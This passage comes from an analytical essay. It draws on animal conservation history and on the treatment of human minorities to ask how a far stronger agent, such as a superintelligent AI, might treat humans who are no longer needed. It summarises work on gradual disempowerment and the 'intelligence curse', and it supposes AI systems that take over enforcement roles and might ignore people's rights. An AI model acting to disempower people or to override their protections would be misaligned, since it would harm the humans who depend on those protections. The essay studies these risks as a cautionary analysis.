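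| Animals | The kind | The individuals | A tolerable life |
|---|---|---|---|
| American farm horses | Survived in much smaller numbers, with many draught breeds now rare | Many probably worked into old age, but millions went to slaughter | Often hard at work; probably better for many riding horses today |
| Turnspit dogs | Died out | Nobody recorded what happened to the last ones | Probably not |
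| Chickens | Multiplied, but many breeds are at risk | Most die within weeks, and many males on their first day | Not for most |
| Cattle and aurochs | Cattle multiplied, and the aurochs died out | Farmers kill most cattle long before old age | Sometimes, for part of their lives |
| Large whales | Every species survived, some barely | Whalers killed nearly 2.9 million in a century | Yes, for those the whalers missed |

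How long an animal lived depended largely on what people wanted from it. A trained horse was worth more alive than dead for perhaps fifteen years, so its owner had a reason to feed it and treat its illnesses. A meat chicken is worth most at about six weeks, so it is slaughtered then. A weaker agent that relied on being useful to survive would do better as a worker than as a source of meat or oil, but it would be more vulnerable to being replaced by a better worker.

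Finding a replacement for what the animals provided harmed horses but helped whales, partly because people had to feed horses, while whales fed themselves. A farmer who bought a tractor saved the cost of hay by getting rid of his horse. When people stopped wanting whale oil, nobody could save money by killing whales. The aurochs also fed itself, but this didn't save it, because it grazed on land that people wanted for their cattle.

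## What happened to animals valued for beauty, rarity or display

The European bison shared its forests with the aurochs and outlived it by three centuries. Farmers got no milk or plowing from it, but kings liked to hunt it and give live ones as presents. People have kept many other animals for their looks or rarity, or to impress visitors. The keepers' motives are usually mixed. A zookeeper may admire tigers, for example, but also needs to sell tickets. Still, these animals are the best historical evidence of how well beauty and novelty protect a being that does no work.

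### Survivors in parks and collections

In 1914 more than 700 European bison lived in Białowieża, a forest on what is now the border between Poland and Belarus, where the tsar's foresters fed them hay in winter. Soldiers and poachers killed nearly all of them during the First World War and the chaos after it. The last wild European bison died in the Caucasus in 1927. The species survived because earlier tsars had given some bison to foreign zoos and landowners. About fifty were alive in captivity in the 1920s, and every European bison today descends from twelve animals. Breeders began releasing bison into Białowieża in 1952. In 2019 about 6,200 European bison lived free.

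Père David's deer came even closer to extinction. By the nineteenth century it lived only in the Chinese emperor's hunting park south of Beijing, where the French missionary Armand David saw it over the wall in 1865. European zoos then obtained a few. In 1895 a flood broke the wall, and hungry people ate many of the deer that got out. Soldiers killed most of the rest in 1900, during the Boxer uprising. Around that time the Duke of Bedford gathered eighteen deer from European zoos at Woburn Abbey, his estate in England, and all Père David's deer now alive descend from that herd. The first ones went back to China in 1985, and more than 10,000 live there today.

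In both cases, the owner with the most power over the animals failed to keep them alive, and the species survived because somebody elsewhere had wanted a few. This reflects well on collectors, but a being that depends on a single stronger agent would have no other owner to take over if that agent lost interest.

The giant panda's admirers had to protect it where it lived, which took much more land. A survey in the 1980s found about 1,100 wild pandas, and one that ended in 2014 found 1,864. Better counting probably explains some of the increase, but the Chinese government had also punished poachers severely, stopped commercial logging in the panda's forests in 1998 and created dozens of reserves. Foreign zoos pay up to $1 million a year to borrow a pair. In 2016 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main international list of threatened species, moved the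 panda from "endangered" to "vulnerable", a less serious category.

People's love of pandas did much less for the animals around them. Since the 1960s, leopards have disappeared from about four-fifths of the panda reserves, and wolves from about three-quarters.

### When rarity makes an animal worth killing

The duke wanted live deer that would breed. Other collectors want a skin, an egg or a pair of horns, and will pay somebody to kill the animal.

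In some of the whaling models, the last few animals were safe because they cost too much to find. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, asked what happens if buyers pay more for an animal because so few are left. They started from a standard model in which anyone may hunt, and in which more people hunt when it is profitable. If x animals are left, catching one costs

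c/(qx)

Here c is the cost of a unit of hunting effort, such as a day at sea, and q measures how easy the animal is to catch. The cost of catching one animal doubles each time the population halves. If the price is fixed, hunters always stop before they kill the last animal. But if scarcity raises the price faster than it raises the cost, hunting becomes profitable again when very few animals are left. Each kill then makes the next one more profitable, until the animal is extinct.

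Courchamp and colleagues call this the anthropogenic Allee effect. An ordinary Allee effect occurs when animals breed or survive less well because there are few of them, as when they can't find mates. In the anthropogenic version, the extra danger comes from human buyers.

Suppose a seabird lives on an island, and finding one costs $100,000/x, where x is the number of birds left. Cooks pay $50 for a bird, so hunting stops being profitable when fewer than 2,000 remain. Now suppose collectors also start buying, and the price rises to 50 + 9,500,000/x² dollars.

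| Birds left | Cost of finding one | Price from cooks alone | Price with collectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $25 | $50 | $51 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $50 | $60 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $50 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $2,000 | $50 | $3,850 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $50 | $95,050 |

At first the collectors make little difference, because hunting still stops being profitable once the flock falls to about 1,900 birds. If a storm reduces the flock to 300, hunters stay home and the birds recover. But if it reduces the flock to 90, hunters can profit from killing every bird that is left.

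This happens in the model because anyone may hunt, so someone who owned the whole island could prevent it. But the owner wouldn't want the birds to recover, because at the collectors' prices a flock of fifty is worth $192,500 and a flock of a thousand only $59,500. An agent that valued people for their rarity might likewise take great care to keep a few of them but see no reason to let their numbers grow.

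Good evidence shows that rarer animals cost more. Courchamp and colleagues report that villagers in Papua New Guinea got higher prices for rarer butterflies, after allowing for size. Hunting companies charged more for rarer kinds of wild sheep and goats, and wealthy hunters have paid more than $400,000 at auction to shoot a single sheep. Novelty can be as dangerous to an animal as rarity. As soon as scientists described a new turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti, it became sought after in the pet trade, selling for up to $2,000, and it is now nearly extinct in the wild.

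Even official protection can attract buyers, because it marks an animal as rare. Courchamp and colleagues looked at species that had moved to the strictest category of the international treaty on wildlife trade. Of the 89 with any recorded illegal trade, 23 had a marked peak around the time of the change.

It is harder to show that high prices cause extinctions, and Courchamp and colleagues acknowledge that correlation doesn't prove causation. *Fatal attraction*, a later paper on the same effect, points out that the theory depends on people valuing rarity for itself, which still had to be shown. Some losses also have a simpler explanation. *Primates in peril* notes that hunters looking for common animals also take rare ones they happen to meet, as whalers did, so a species can die out even if nobody pays extra for it.

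The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, is the best-known animal that collectors may have helped drive to extinction. Sailors killed most of the birds for meat, feathers and oil. Once the auk was rare, museums and private collectors competed for its skins and eggs. In June 1844 a party of Icelanders rowed to the island of Eldey because a dealer would pay for auks. They found one pair with an egg, strangled both birds and left the egg broken. Nobody has reliably recorded a breeding pair since. About eighty skins survive, and a museum in Copenhagen has the organs of the Eldey birds in jars.

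Some of the buyers were ornithologists with a sincere interest in the auk, but a dead one met most of their needs. Each could reasonably think that the species was doomed anyway, so he might as well have a specimen.

### Popular animals in decline

Most people who love tigers don't want to own one, so their affection doesn't create this kind of demand. In *The paradoxical extinction of the most charismatic animals*, Courchamp, Jaric and colleagues (2018) studied how the best-loved animals were doing. To identify these animals, they combined an online survey of 4,522 people, a questionnaire for 224 schoolchildren, the animals shown on the websites of zoos in the world's hundred largest cities, and those on the covers of Disney and Pixar films. The ten most charismatic were the tiger, lion, elephant, giraffe, leopard, panda, cheetah, polar bear, gray wolf and gorilla.

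All of these animals except the gray wolf were threatened with extinction. Giraffe numbers had fallen by 38% in thirty years, and African lion numbers by 54%. Only the panda was clearly increasing, and it lived in 33 separate populations on less than 1% of its historic range. Direct killing was one of the main causes of decline, even though so many people say they love these animals.

About half of the people questioned didn't know which of the ten animals were endangered, though most people knew about pandas, tigers and polar bears. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles did no better than the general public. Courchamp and colleagues suggest that people judge how common an animal is by how often they see pictures of it. They asked 42 volunteers in France to record every one of the ten animals they saw in a week, including those in books, advertisements and shops. The volunteers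 saw an average of 4.4 lions a day. In 2010, French shops sold 800,000 copies of one giraffe-shaped baby toy, more than eight times the number of living giraffes.

This is a hypothesis, and Courchamp and colleagues say it would be difficult to prove. Their list also doesn't show that popularity harms an animal. All ten are large mammals that need a lot of land, and many less popular large mammals are also at risk. To test whether charm helps, researchers would have to compare animals that live in similar places and differ mainly in their looks. Tigers have also done better since the study, which counted 3,159 of them. The IUCN estimated in 2022 that there were between 3,726 and 5,578, though better surveys account for part of the difference.

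People's affection for giraffes depends little on whether any giraffes exist. A child can love giraffes for years because of a toy and a film, and would probably still love them if the last wild one died. Records and simulations create the same problem for a being that hopes to survive by being interesting.

### Musk's chimpanzees

Musk's claim to Patel about protected zones for chimpanzees is true. But in 2018 he had used chimpanzees as a warning, telling Axios that humans had become much smarter than other primates and pushed them "into a very small habitat".

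The population figures fit the warning better. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* reports that Africa once had one to two million chimpanzees and now has fewer than 460,000, and that their number will probably fall by more than half over the next 75 years. Chimpanzees are hard to count in dense forest, and *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives a much lower estimate of 172,000 to 300,000. It also lists four countries where chimpanzees have died out.

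National protected areas cover only 17% of the range of the western chimpanzee, the most threatened of the four subspecies. According to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, the subspecies' population fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014, mainly because of farming, poaching and mining. About 52,800 are left, and more than a tenth of them live where large infrastructure projects are planned. IUCN (2016) expected chimpanzees to keep declining even though many populations live in protected areas. *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem* found that numbers in one region of Tanzania were falling by 2.41% a year, which would halve them in about 28 years.

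Hardly anyone wants chimpanzees to die out, yet farmers clear chimpanzee habitat to grow cassava and companies clear it to mine iron ore. Musk is right that people have chosen not to exterminate chimpanzees, but that choice has done little to slow their decline.

He could reply that humans are a poor model of a superintelligence because they are many agents and often short of money. Some of the people who live near chimpanzees are among the poorest in the world, and their governments can't afford enough rangers. A single agent with vast resources could guard a zone far better if it wanted to. This is reasonable, but it assumes the agent would care enough to guard the zone, and the existence of chimpanzees shows only that humans haven't tried to kill them all.

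Being watched has had mixed effects on apes. In 2013 a human cold virus killed five of the 56 chimpanzees in a community that scientists were studying in Uganda. But tourists have greatly helped mountain gorillas. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with them, which helps to pay for guards and vets, and the number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016. Most eastern gorillas, the species that includes mountain gorillas, live elsewhere and have few visitors. Discover Wildlife's *Giant panda population on the rise while eastern gorillas face extinction* reports that the species as a whole declined by more than 70% in twenty years.

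### Surplus animals in zoos

Zoos protect animals from poachers and miners, but they have limited space and may not want every animal born there. In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe. Staff dissected him in front of visitors, including children, and fed much of him to the lions. More than 20,000 people had signed a petition to save him, and other zoos had offered to take him.

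The zoo killed Marius because his genes were already common among giraffes in European zoos, which manage them as a single breeding population. Moving him to another zoo would have taken a place from a giraffe with rarer genes. By Weitzman's formula, Marius had almost no distinctiveness, however appealing he was. At the time, the head of the European zoo association estimated that zoos in Europe killed 3,000 to 5,000 animals a year to manage their populations.

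In July 2025, the zoo in Nuremberg, Germany, killed 12 healthy Guinea baboons. Its group had grown to more than 40 in an enclosure meant for about 25, and the crowded animals were injuring each other. The zoo had sent some to other zoos over the years and tried contraception, but it couldn't find any more places it considered suitable. Keepers fed some of the bodies to the zoo's predators.

Zoos could avoid most of this killing by preventing more births, as many American zoos do. European zoos often object that raising young is a large part of an animal's life, and that females kept on contraceptives may later be unable to breed. The owner of the rare sheep faced a similar choice between slaughtering animals that had bred and sterilising the flock. Visitors who love an animal usually want it to live, but in Copenhagen and Nuremberg the people who ran the breeding programs made the decision,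 and they were responsible for the population as a whole.

### The Marineland belugas

An animal on display is also in danger if visitors stop coming. Marineland, a once popular park at Niagara Falls in Canada, closed in 2024 but still had about thirty beluga whales. They were expensive to keep without ticket sales; the two that later went to Atlanta each eat about 40 pounds of fish a day. Origo's *30 bálnát mentettek meg az elaltatástól Kanadában* (2026) cites a count by The Canadian Press that about twenty whales died at the park between 2019 and September 2025.

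Marineland tried to move its remaining belugas to a theme park in China. The Canadian government refused permission under a 2019 law against keeping whales and dolphins captive for entertainment, according to Newsbeast's *Αγώνας δρόμου για να σωθούν οι 30 φάλαινες μπελουγκα στον Καναδά*. The park then said that it might have to kill them. The law kept the whales from being sent to perform again but did not provide for their care.

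American and Spanish aquariums took all thirty belugas and four dolphins in the summer of 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *2 beluga whales settling in at Georgia Aquarium after trip from Canada* (2026) calls belugas a major draw for that aquarium, which has three million visitors a year. Canada required the new owners not to breed the whales, according to Centrum.cz's *Slovo sanktuář zní jako svoboda, ale kytovec zůstává za sítí* (2026). The whales may therefore live out their lives in aquariums without leaving any descendants there. The species doesn't depend on their breeding, since well over 100,000 belugas live in the wild.

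The rescue came late for some of the animals. CBS News' *Necropsy reports show rescued belugas at Shedd Aquarium had suffered organ damage* reports that American officials had warned in June that the whales were "health-compromised". Four of the ten belugas that went to the Shedd Aquarium in Chicago died between August and October. Another beluga and a dolphin died in Spain. The sixth beluga to die was Cyprus, a nine-year-old male in San Diego. CityNews' *Beluga rescued from closed Ontario park dies in California* (2026) reports that he had seemed to be doing well until he stopped eating two days before his death.

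On November 2 the Shedd Aquarium released its findings on two of its belugas that had died. FOX 32 Chicago's *Shedd Aquarium reveals new findings in deaths of 2 rescued belugas* reports that both had depleted fat reserves and damage to several organs, consistent with years of poor nutrition, though the examinations didn't establish a single cause of death. The six surviving belugas there were eating full meals. So some of these whales were probably poorly nourished for years in a place that existed to show them to the public.

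Animal welfare groups had suggested sending the belugas to a fenced-off bay in Nova Scotia. Origo reports that the bay could eventually hold 12 to 15 whales, but construction had only recently begun and the organisers still needed six million Canadian dollars. Keeping whales is harder to fund without paying visitors.

### Wild horses

A law can protect an animal even if nobody makes money from keeping it alive. The wild horses of the American West descend from domestic horses that escaped or were turned loose. In the first half of the twentieth century, hunters chased them with trucks and airplanes and sold them for pet food. Velma Johnston, a secretary from Nevada, campaigned against this for years, and thousands of schoolchildren wrote to Congress. In 1971 Congress voted unanimously to protect the horses and wild donkeys on public land as "living symbols of the historic and pioneer spirit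 of the West".

The law kept them in existence. The government estimated that there were about 25,000 horses and donkeys in 1971 and about 73,000 in 2025. But a herd can grow by 15 to 20% a year, and the Bureau of Land Management, which is responsible for most of the animals, says the land can support fewer than 26,000. Cattle ranchers want the grass, and some conservationists want it for native wildlife. The bureau therefore rounds up thousands of horses a year, usually with helicopters. It offers them for adoption, but more than 60,000 animals now live in its corrals and rented pastures. Keeping them there costs about $100 million a year.

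Under a 1978 amendment, the US Bureau of Land Management must humanely kill healthy surplus wild horses if nobody will adopt them. In most years since the late 1980s, Congress has forbidden the bureau to spend money on this. In 2016 the bureau's advisory board recommended that it kill the roughly 45,000 animals it then held or sell them without restriction. The bureau declined within days, after a public outcry. The following year the Trump administration asked Congress to lift the spending ban, but Congress kept it.

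Millions of working horses went to slaughter after tractors replaced them, so horses valued as symbols have fared better than those valued for their work. But the protection is weaker for a horse that leaves the government's care. From 2019 the bureau paid people $1,000 to adopt a horse, and The New York Times found in 2021 that some took the money and then sent the horse to an auction where slaughterhouse buyers bid. The lives of the horses still in government care depend on a budget provision that Congress must renew every year.

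### The snail darter

The snail darter, a brownish, snail-eating fish about three inches long, had no admirers to write to Congress on its behalf. Nobody had noticed it until a zoologist found it in the Little Tennessee River in 1973. That year Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies from doing anything that would wipe out a listed species. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, was already building the Tellico Dam downstream and had spent most of the money for it.

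Opponents of the dam, who included farmers about to lose their land, used the fish as grounds to sue the agency. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three. It held that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost", so the judges couldn't weigh the fish against a nearly finished dam. For a short time, a powerful party treated a species' survival as a fixed limit on its other plans, even though the species had no use and little appeal.

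Congress responded by creating a committee that could grant exceptions. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused one for the dam, because even finishing it would cost more than it was worth. The dam's supporters then added a few lines to a spending bill that exempted the dam from the law, and President Carter signed the bill in September. The gates closed in November, and the reservoir flooded the darter's home.

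The fish survived anyway. Biologists had moved some to other rivers, and others soon found previously unknown populations. In 2022 the government took it off the endangered list. The Act had given people several years to move the darter, but its limit bound only the agency and the courts. Congress could vote to lift it, and did so for a dam that its own committee considered a waste of money.

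## Human minorities and citizens whose rulers needed them

Unlike the snail darter, which needed people to go to court for it, a human minority can hire its own lawyers, organise a boycott or move to another town. Historians have used town records to study whether minorities were safer where the majority needed their services.

The experience of the groups in these studies can show what happens when a strong party depends on a weaker one, and when that dependence ends. But these groups were the moral and intellectual equals of the people who ruled or outnumbered them, so their experience can't show how a party with far greater abilities would behave.

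### Ports on the Indian Ocean

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims ran most of the shipping between India and the Middle East. The pilgrimage to Mecca created a huge textile market that non-Muslims couldn't enter, so Hindu merchants needed Muslim partners to sell cloth there. That need could outweigh old grievances. In 1026 Mahmud of Ghazni, a Muslim ruler from Afghanistan, sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath and killed many of the town's people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader to get him to settle in the neighboring port.

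Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, asked whether towns that had lived off this trade were still more peaceful long after it ended. He starts from a model in which locals and outsiders can trade with each other, attack each other or leave. If both sell the same thing, a strong local has reason to attack an outsider, both to take his property and to get rid of a competitor. If they sell things that go together, as a weaver and a shipowner do, a local who drives the outsider away loses his own market.

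In the model, peace lasts only if the locals can't seize or copy whatever makes the outsiders valuable. They could seize a warehouse or eventually learn a craft, but they couldn't take over a network of contacts that stretched to Mecca. Peace also requires the outsiders to share their gains, since a few very rich traders are tempting to rob in a bad year. Any Muslim could join the pilgrimage trade, so the shippers competed and their Hindu customers got better prices.

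Jha identified 59 medieval ports and counted riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950, long after European ships had ended Muslim dominance at sea. About 10% of the ports had at least one riot, compared with 42% of other towns. After allowing for geography and earlier history, he estimates that being a medieval port lowered the chance of any riot by about 25 percentage points and cut the number of riots by about four-fifths. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, conditions that usually go with more violence. Between 1950 and 1995 they still had fewer than half as many riots as similar towns.

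Muslim traders may simply have chosen places where people were already tolerant. To test this, Jha used the shape of the old coastline. Medieval ships needed shelter from monsoon storms, and 81% of the ports were near a natural inlet. An inlet presumably has no effect of its own on tolerance. Estimates based on the inlets point the same way but are imprecise. For the chance of any riot, only one of the six estimates is statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

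A good part of the raw gap in riots between medieval ports and other towns may come from being on the coast. Among towns that had an inlet but never became medieval ports, 17% had a riot, which is much closer to the ports' 10% than to the 42% for other towns. But when Jha compares only towns within 100 km of the sea, the ports are still about 19 percentage points less likely to have had a riot.

His other comparisons are more convincing, because they separate this kind of trade from trade in general. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than others. Thirteen medieval ports that had silted up and lost their shipping were about as peaceful as the other medieval ports. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindu merchants could copy the Muslim networks by passing goods along in short stages, tended to have more riots. So did towns with Mughal mints, where Hindu and Muslim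 craftsmen probably competed for the same wealthy patrons.

The peace lasted about two centuries longer than the service that had produced it. Jha thinks it lasted because people had built organisations and habits around the trade. In Surat, the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, kept to lines of business that many Hindus avoided, and paid for clinics that treated everyone. The persistence of the peace is probably the most hopeful finding for anyone who expects to stop being needed. However, the Bohras' work still complemented their neighbours', so they were still needed, though in a different way. By 1995, most of the medieval ports had also had at least one riot.

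### Moneylenders after the Reformation

Jews in medieval Germany also provided a service that their neighbours couldn't easily copy, in their case because of a rule. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but tolerated Jews who did. Jews were also more likely to be able to read and do sums, and moneylending became their main occupation.

After the Protestant Reformation began in 1517, the rule against lending at interest lost much of its force in places that left the Catholic Church. Martin Luther disliked such lending but tolerated it, and John Calvin defended it. Protestants also set up schools. So Jews in Protestant areas faced new competitors, although they were no worse at lending than before.

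In *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (2019), Becker and Pascali found that after the Reformation, persecution of Jews became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, especially where Jews had been established as moneylenders. For their 2018 working paper, they recorded whether Jews had been killed or expelled in each of 1,298 cities, century by century from 1300 to 1700, and found that this happened in 13% of cases. After the Reformation, the risk in Protestant cities rose by about 5 percentage points relative to Catholic cities. Persecution was becoming rarer overall, but in the sixteenth century it rose in absolute terms in Protestant cities.

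The change was largest in trading cities where Jews had been lenders. The share of these cities with a killing or expulsion of Jews in a given century rose from about 30% to 40% in those that became Protestant and fell from 40% to 10% in those that stayed Catholic. Protestant and Catholic cities with no record of Jewish lending hardly diverged.

Becker and Pascali also used a computer program to sort the titles of more than 88,000 books by whether they seemed hostile to Jews. After the Reformation, the hostile share rose by about 0.3 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, while the average share was only 0.3%. This result is less secure, because it loses statistical significance if cities that printed few books count as much as the big printing centres.

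Competition may not be the whole explanation. Late in his life Luther urged rulers to burn synagogues and drive the Jews out, and his followers may have listened to him whether or not they competed with Jewish lenders. Becker and Pascali answer by looking at areas with Calvinist rulers. Calvin was friendlier to moneylending than Luther and wrote much less against Jews, so if preaching were the cause, the change should have been smaller there, but it was larger. This is a good reply, though Germany had far fewer Calvinists than Lutherans. Another weakness is that nobody has measured how much business Jewish lenders lost to Christians in the decades after 1517. The best evidence comes from 1882, when Jews had a smaller share of banking in the Protestant parts of Prussia than in the Catholic parts.

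The same figures show that being needed gave Jews little protection. Before the Reformation, in the trading cities where Jewish lenders were presumably most useful, a community had a 30 to 40% chance each century that its neighbours or rulers would kill or expel at least some of its members. Rulers often expelled Jews and invited them back a few years later. A prince who wanted credit needed some Jewish lenders, but he seldom needed the particular families he had driven out. Jews also paid special taxes for protection, which gave rulers a reason to allow occasional violence, since a frightened community would pay more.

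### The Black Death

Plague reached Europe in 1347 and killed at least a third of the population within a few years. Many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells, and mobs and town governments destroyed hundreds of Jewish communities.

*Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) presents a theory of when a disaster leads to persecution. A disaster makes people look for somebody to blame. But people who have already lost much of what they had would be hurt most by losing their lenders, merchants and doctors as well. If the minority does work that the majority needs, a very severe disaster may therefore be less dangerous to it than a moderate one.

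The city records fit this fairly well. The published version, *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (2019), reports that the plague made persecution more likely overall, but that cities where more people died were less likely to persecute. Among cities with similar death rates, persecution was less likely where Jews played an important economic role and more likely where people were readier to believe the story about the wells.

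The result on death rates has other possible explanations. A city that had lost half its people may have been too disorganised to carry out a massacre, whatever its survivors wanted. Some cities killed their Jews before the plague arrived, when nobody knew how many workers the city would lose.

Strasbourg's city council tried to protect the city's Jews, but in February 1349 the guilds overthrew it, and the new council had hundreds of Jews burned to death. The city then cancelled the debts Christians owed them and shared out their cash. A local chronicler thought they would have lived if they had been poor and the lords of the region hadn't been in debt to them.

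Lending is a dangerous way to be useful, because a lender provides most of his service when he hands over the money. After that, the borrower has a reason to keep the lender alive only if he expects to borrow again. A borrower who owes more than he can hope to borrow in future gains more from the lender's death than from his survival.

### Useful people who weren't safe

In all three studies, the minority was safer where others couldn't easily get the same service elsewhere. This condition is stricter than comparative advantage, which a group can have in work that other people do better. Jha suggests that the same condition helps explain why Spain expelled its Jews in 1492. Earlier converts from Judaism to Christianity had the same administrative skills, so the rulers no longer needed Jews to run their affairs.

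Idi Amin's Uganda fits less well. In 1972 Amin gave tens of thousands of South Asians ninety days to leave, although they ran much of the country's trade. He handed many of their shops to soldiers and supporters, who couldn't keep them stocked, and the economy shrank. Jha argues that South Asians in East Africa faced violence because their trading networks relied on family and community ties, so outsiders couldn't join and saw little of the profit. That may explain why many Ugandans welcomed the expulsion. But the traders were hard to replace, and this didn't protect them, because Amin either didn't understand what he would lose or didn't care. In the 1990s a later government invited them back and returned some of their property.

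Being useful can also decide who gets attacked. Becker and Pascali cite research by Grosfeld and colleagues on pogroms in the western Russian Empire between 1800 and 1927. When harvests failed during political turmoil, violence broke out in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade. Failed harvests without turmoil didn't have this effect. One likely reason is that a peasant who expects to deal with the same lender next year has something to lose by attacking him. During a revolution, the peasant can't be sure they will deal with each other again.

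The Łódź ghetto in German-occupied Poland is the hardest case for the idea that being useful protects people. Its Jewish leader, Chaim Rumkowski, believed that the Germans would spare Jews whose work they needed, and the ghetto's workshops made uniforms for the German army. The ghetto outlasted every other large ghetto in Poland. But in September 1942 the Germans took away and murdered more than 15,000 people, mostly children, the old and the sick, who couldn't work. In August 1944, although Germany badly needed labour, they sent more than 60,000 of the remaining people to Auschwitz. Working had kept those who could do it alive for longer, but it couldn't protect them from rulers who wanted them dead for reasons unrelated to work.

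Being needed may keep people alive without giving them a tolerable life. The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe. In England, peasants could slip away to a lord who paid more, and wages eventually rose despite a 1351 law meant to hold them down. Further east, over the next few centuries, many lords who were short of workers tied peasants to the land by force. Historians disagree about why the two regions diverged, but lords in both needed workers, which gave them a reason to feed their peasants and also a reason to stop them from leaving. Jha's model assumes that the outsiders can leave, and much of their protection comes from that.

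### What governments need from citizens

Most citizens of modern states are in a milder version of this position. Governments tax their wages, employ them as clerks and police officers, and need them as soldiers in wartime. A ruler who neglects people too badly may lose revenue, face a strike, or find that the army won't fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence does much to keep governments, markets and culture serving human interests, and that AI could remove it. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing the companies that owned them. If machines also did the policing, a ruler wouldn't depend on human officers to obey orders.

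This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system being hostile. A firm might replace its accountants because software was cheaper, and a ministry might replace its caseworkers to stay within its budget. Each decision could be sensible on its own, but people without wages have less money to spend on campaigns and lawsuits, so each replacement would make the next harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses its influence over what happens to it.

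Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. Some countries with large oil or mineral deposits tend to end up with poor schools and unaccountable governments, which political scientists call the "resource curse". A ruler who earns his money from oil needs pipelines and guards more than he needs an educated public. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale. They predict that once AI removes the economy's need for regular people, states and companies will have no incentive to care about them.

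Oil states give this argument mixed support. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after companies found oil there in the 1990s, yet many of its people remained very poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. Norway also found a lot of oil, but it was already a stable democracy with a well-educated public, and it saved much of the money for later generations.

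Qatar fits the argument less well. Its government provides its citizens with health care, education and well-paid public jobs, although it doesn't need most of them to produce its gas or build its towers. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet have far fewer rights. Qatari citizens do well because they belong to the same nation as the rulers, are often related to them, and could cause trouble if they were unhappy. A government can therefore have reasons to look after people it doesn't need as workers. An AI system, or a ruler whom AI protected from revolt, might have none of these reasons.

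### Votes and laws that outlast the need

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would have time to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques their scenario and one other, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That is a large assumption if the loss takes decades, because for much of that time people would still have votes, jobs to withhold and legal protections, which they could use to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that the loss of power is unstoppable. They call for regulation, international agreements and new research, which they expect to take great effort.

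Votes might protect people as usefulness does now. A politician who needs a group's votes has a reason to protect it even if it produces nothing, and machines can't replace those votes as long as the law lets only people vote. Jha's Indian data offer some support. Since independence, towns have been less likely to have a riot in years when more parties competed seriously for power in their state, probably because Muslim voters could then decide who won. The old trading ports had their greatest advantage over other towns in avoiding riots shortly before elections in states with little competition, when politicians had less reason to protect minorities. Votes and local ties seem to have partly substituted for each other.

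A right can also last longer than the need that helped create it. During the Vietnam War the American government could draft men at 18, but most states didn't let them vote until they were 21. Campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 the country lowered the voting age to 18. The government stopped drafting people two years later, but the voting age stayed at 18.

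Retired people are a larger example. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich countries spend roughly 8% of national income on their public pensions. Pensioners vote, and most people think it would be shameful to let them starve. But the workers who pay for the pensions also have parents and expect to be old one day, and machines that paid the taxes would have neither reason to support pensions.

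The U.S. Constitution had forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race since 1870, and about 130,000 Black men were registered to vote in Louisiana in 1896. The state then adopted new rules designed to exclude them, and by 1904 only about 1,300 were registered. This happened even though white landowners still needed Black workers. The constitutional guarantee remained law, but it did little good for decades because the people with the power to enforce it chose not to.

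A right that protects people from a stronger party needs someone else strong enough to enforce it. Today the enforcers are judges, officials and soldiers, who are human and have families among the people they protect. If AI systems took over these jobs, the right would depend on whether the systems would obey a government that ordered them to ignore it.

For this reason, Drago and Laine want people to act while they still have some bargaining power. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes building AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, spreading control of it widely, and bringing democratic institutions closer to ordinary people. Making workers more productive would prolong the need for them, and stronger institutions might protect people after that need ended, as the ones in Surat did. But Hindus and Muslims in the medieval ports had needed each other for most of a thousand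 years before the shipping declined, so they had plenty of time to build their institutions.

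## Experiments on people and on language models

An experimenter can describe the same animal to two groups of people and change only what it is for, whereas Jha couldn't rerun the history of an Indian town without its shipping. Such an experiment can test the assumption, made in the earlier example, that the hill farmer's use for her donkey and her fondness for it simply add up. Using an animal might also change how much she cares about it.

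### A tree kangaroo that people eat

In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) asked 80 Americans to read about Bennett's tree kangaroo. They said it lived in Papua New Guinea, where none of the participants had been, so nobody had a personal reason to feel guilty about it. Everyone read that the animal was common and bred quickly. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that storms often knock tree kangaroos out of trees and kill them. A third read that local people hunt and eat them, and a fourth read that local people eat those killed by storms.

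Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how much a tree kangaroo would suffer if somebody harmed it. The two groups that had read about people eating the animal gave lower ratings than the group that had read only the basic description. Whether people hunted the animal or picked it up dead made no detectable difference, and reading about the storms alone didn't lower the ratings. So thinking of the animal as food seems to have been enough to lower them, even though being edible doesn't affect whether an animal feels pain.

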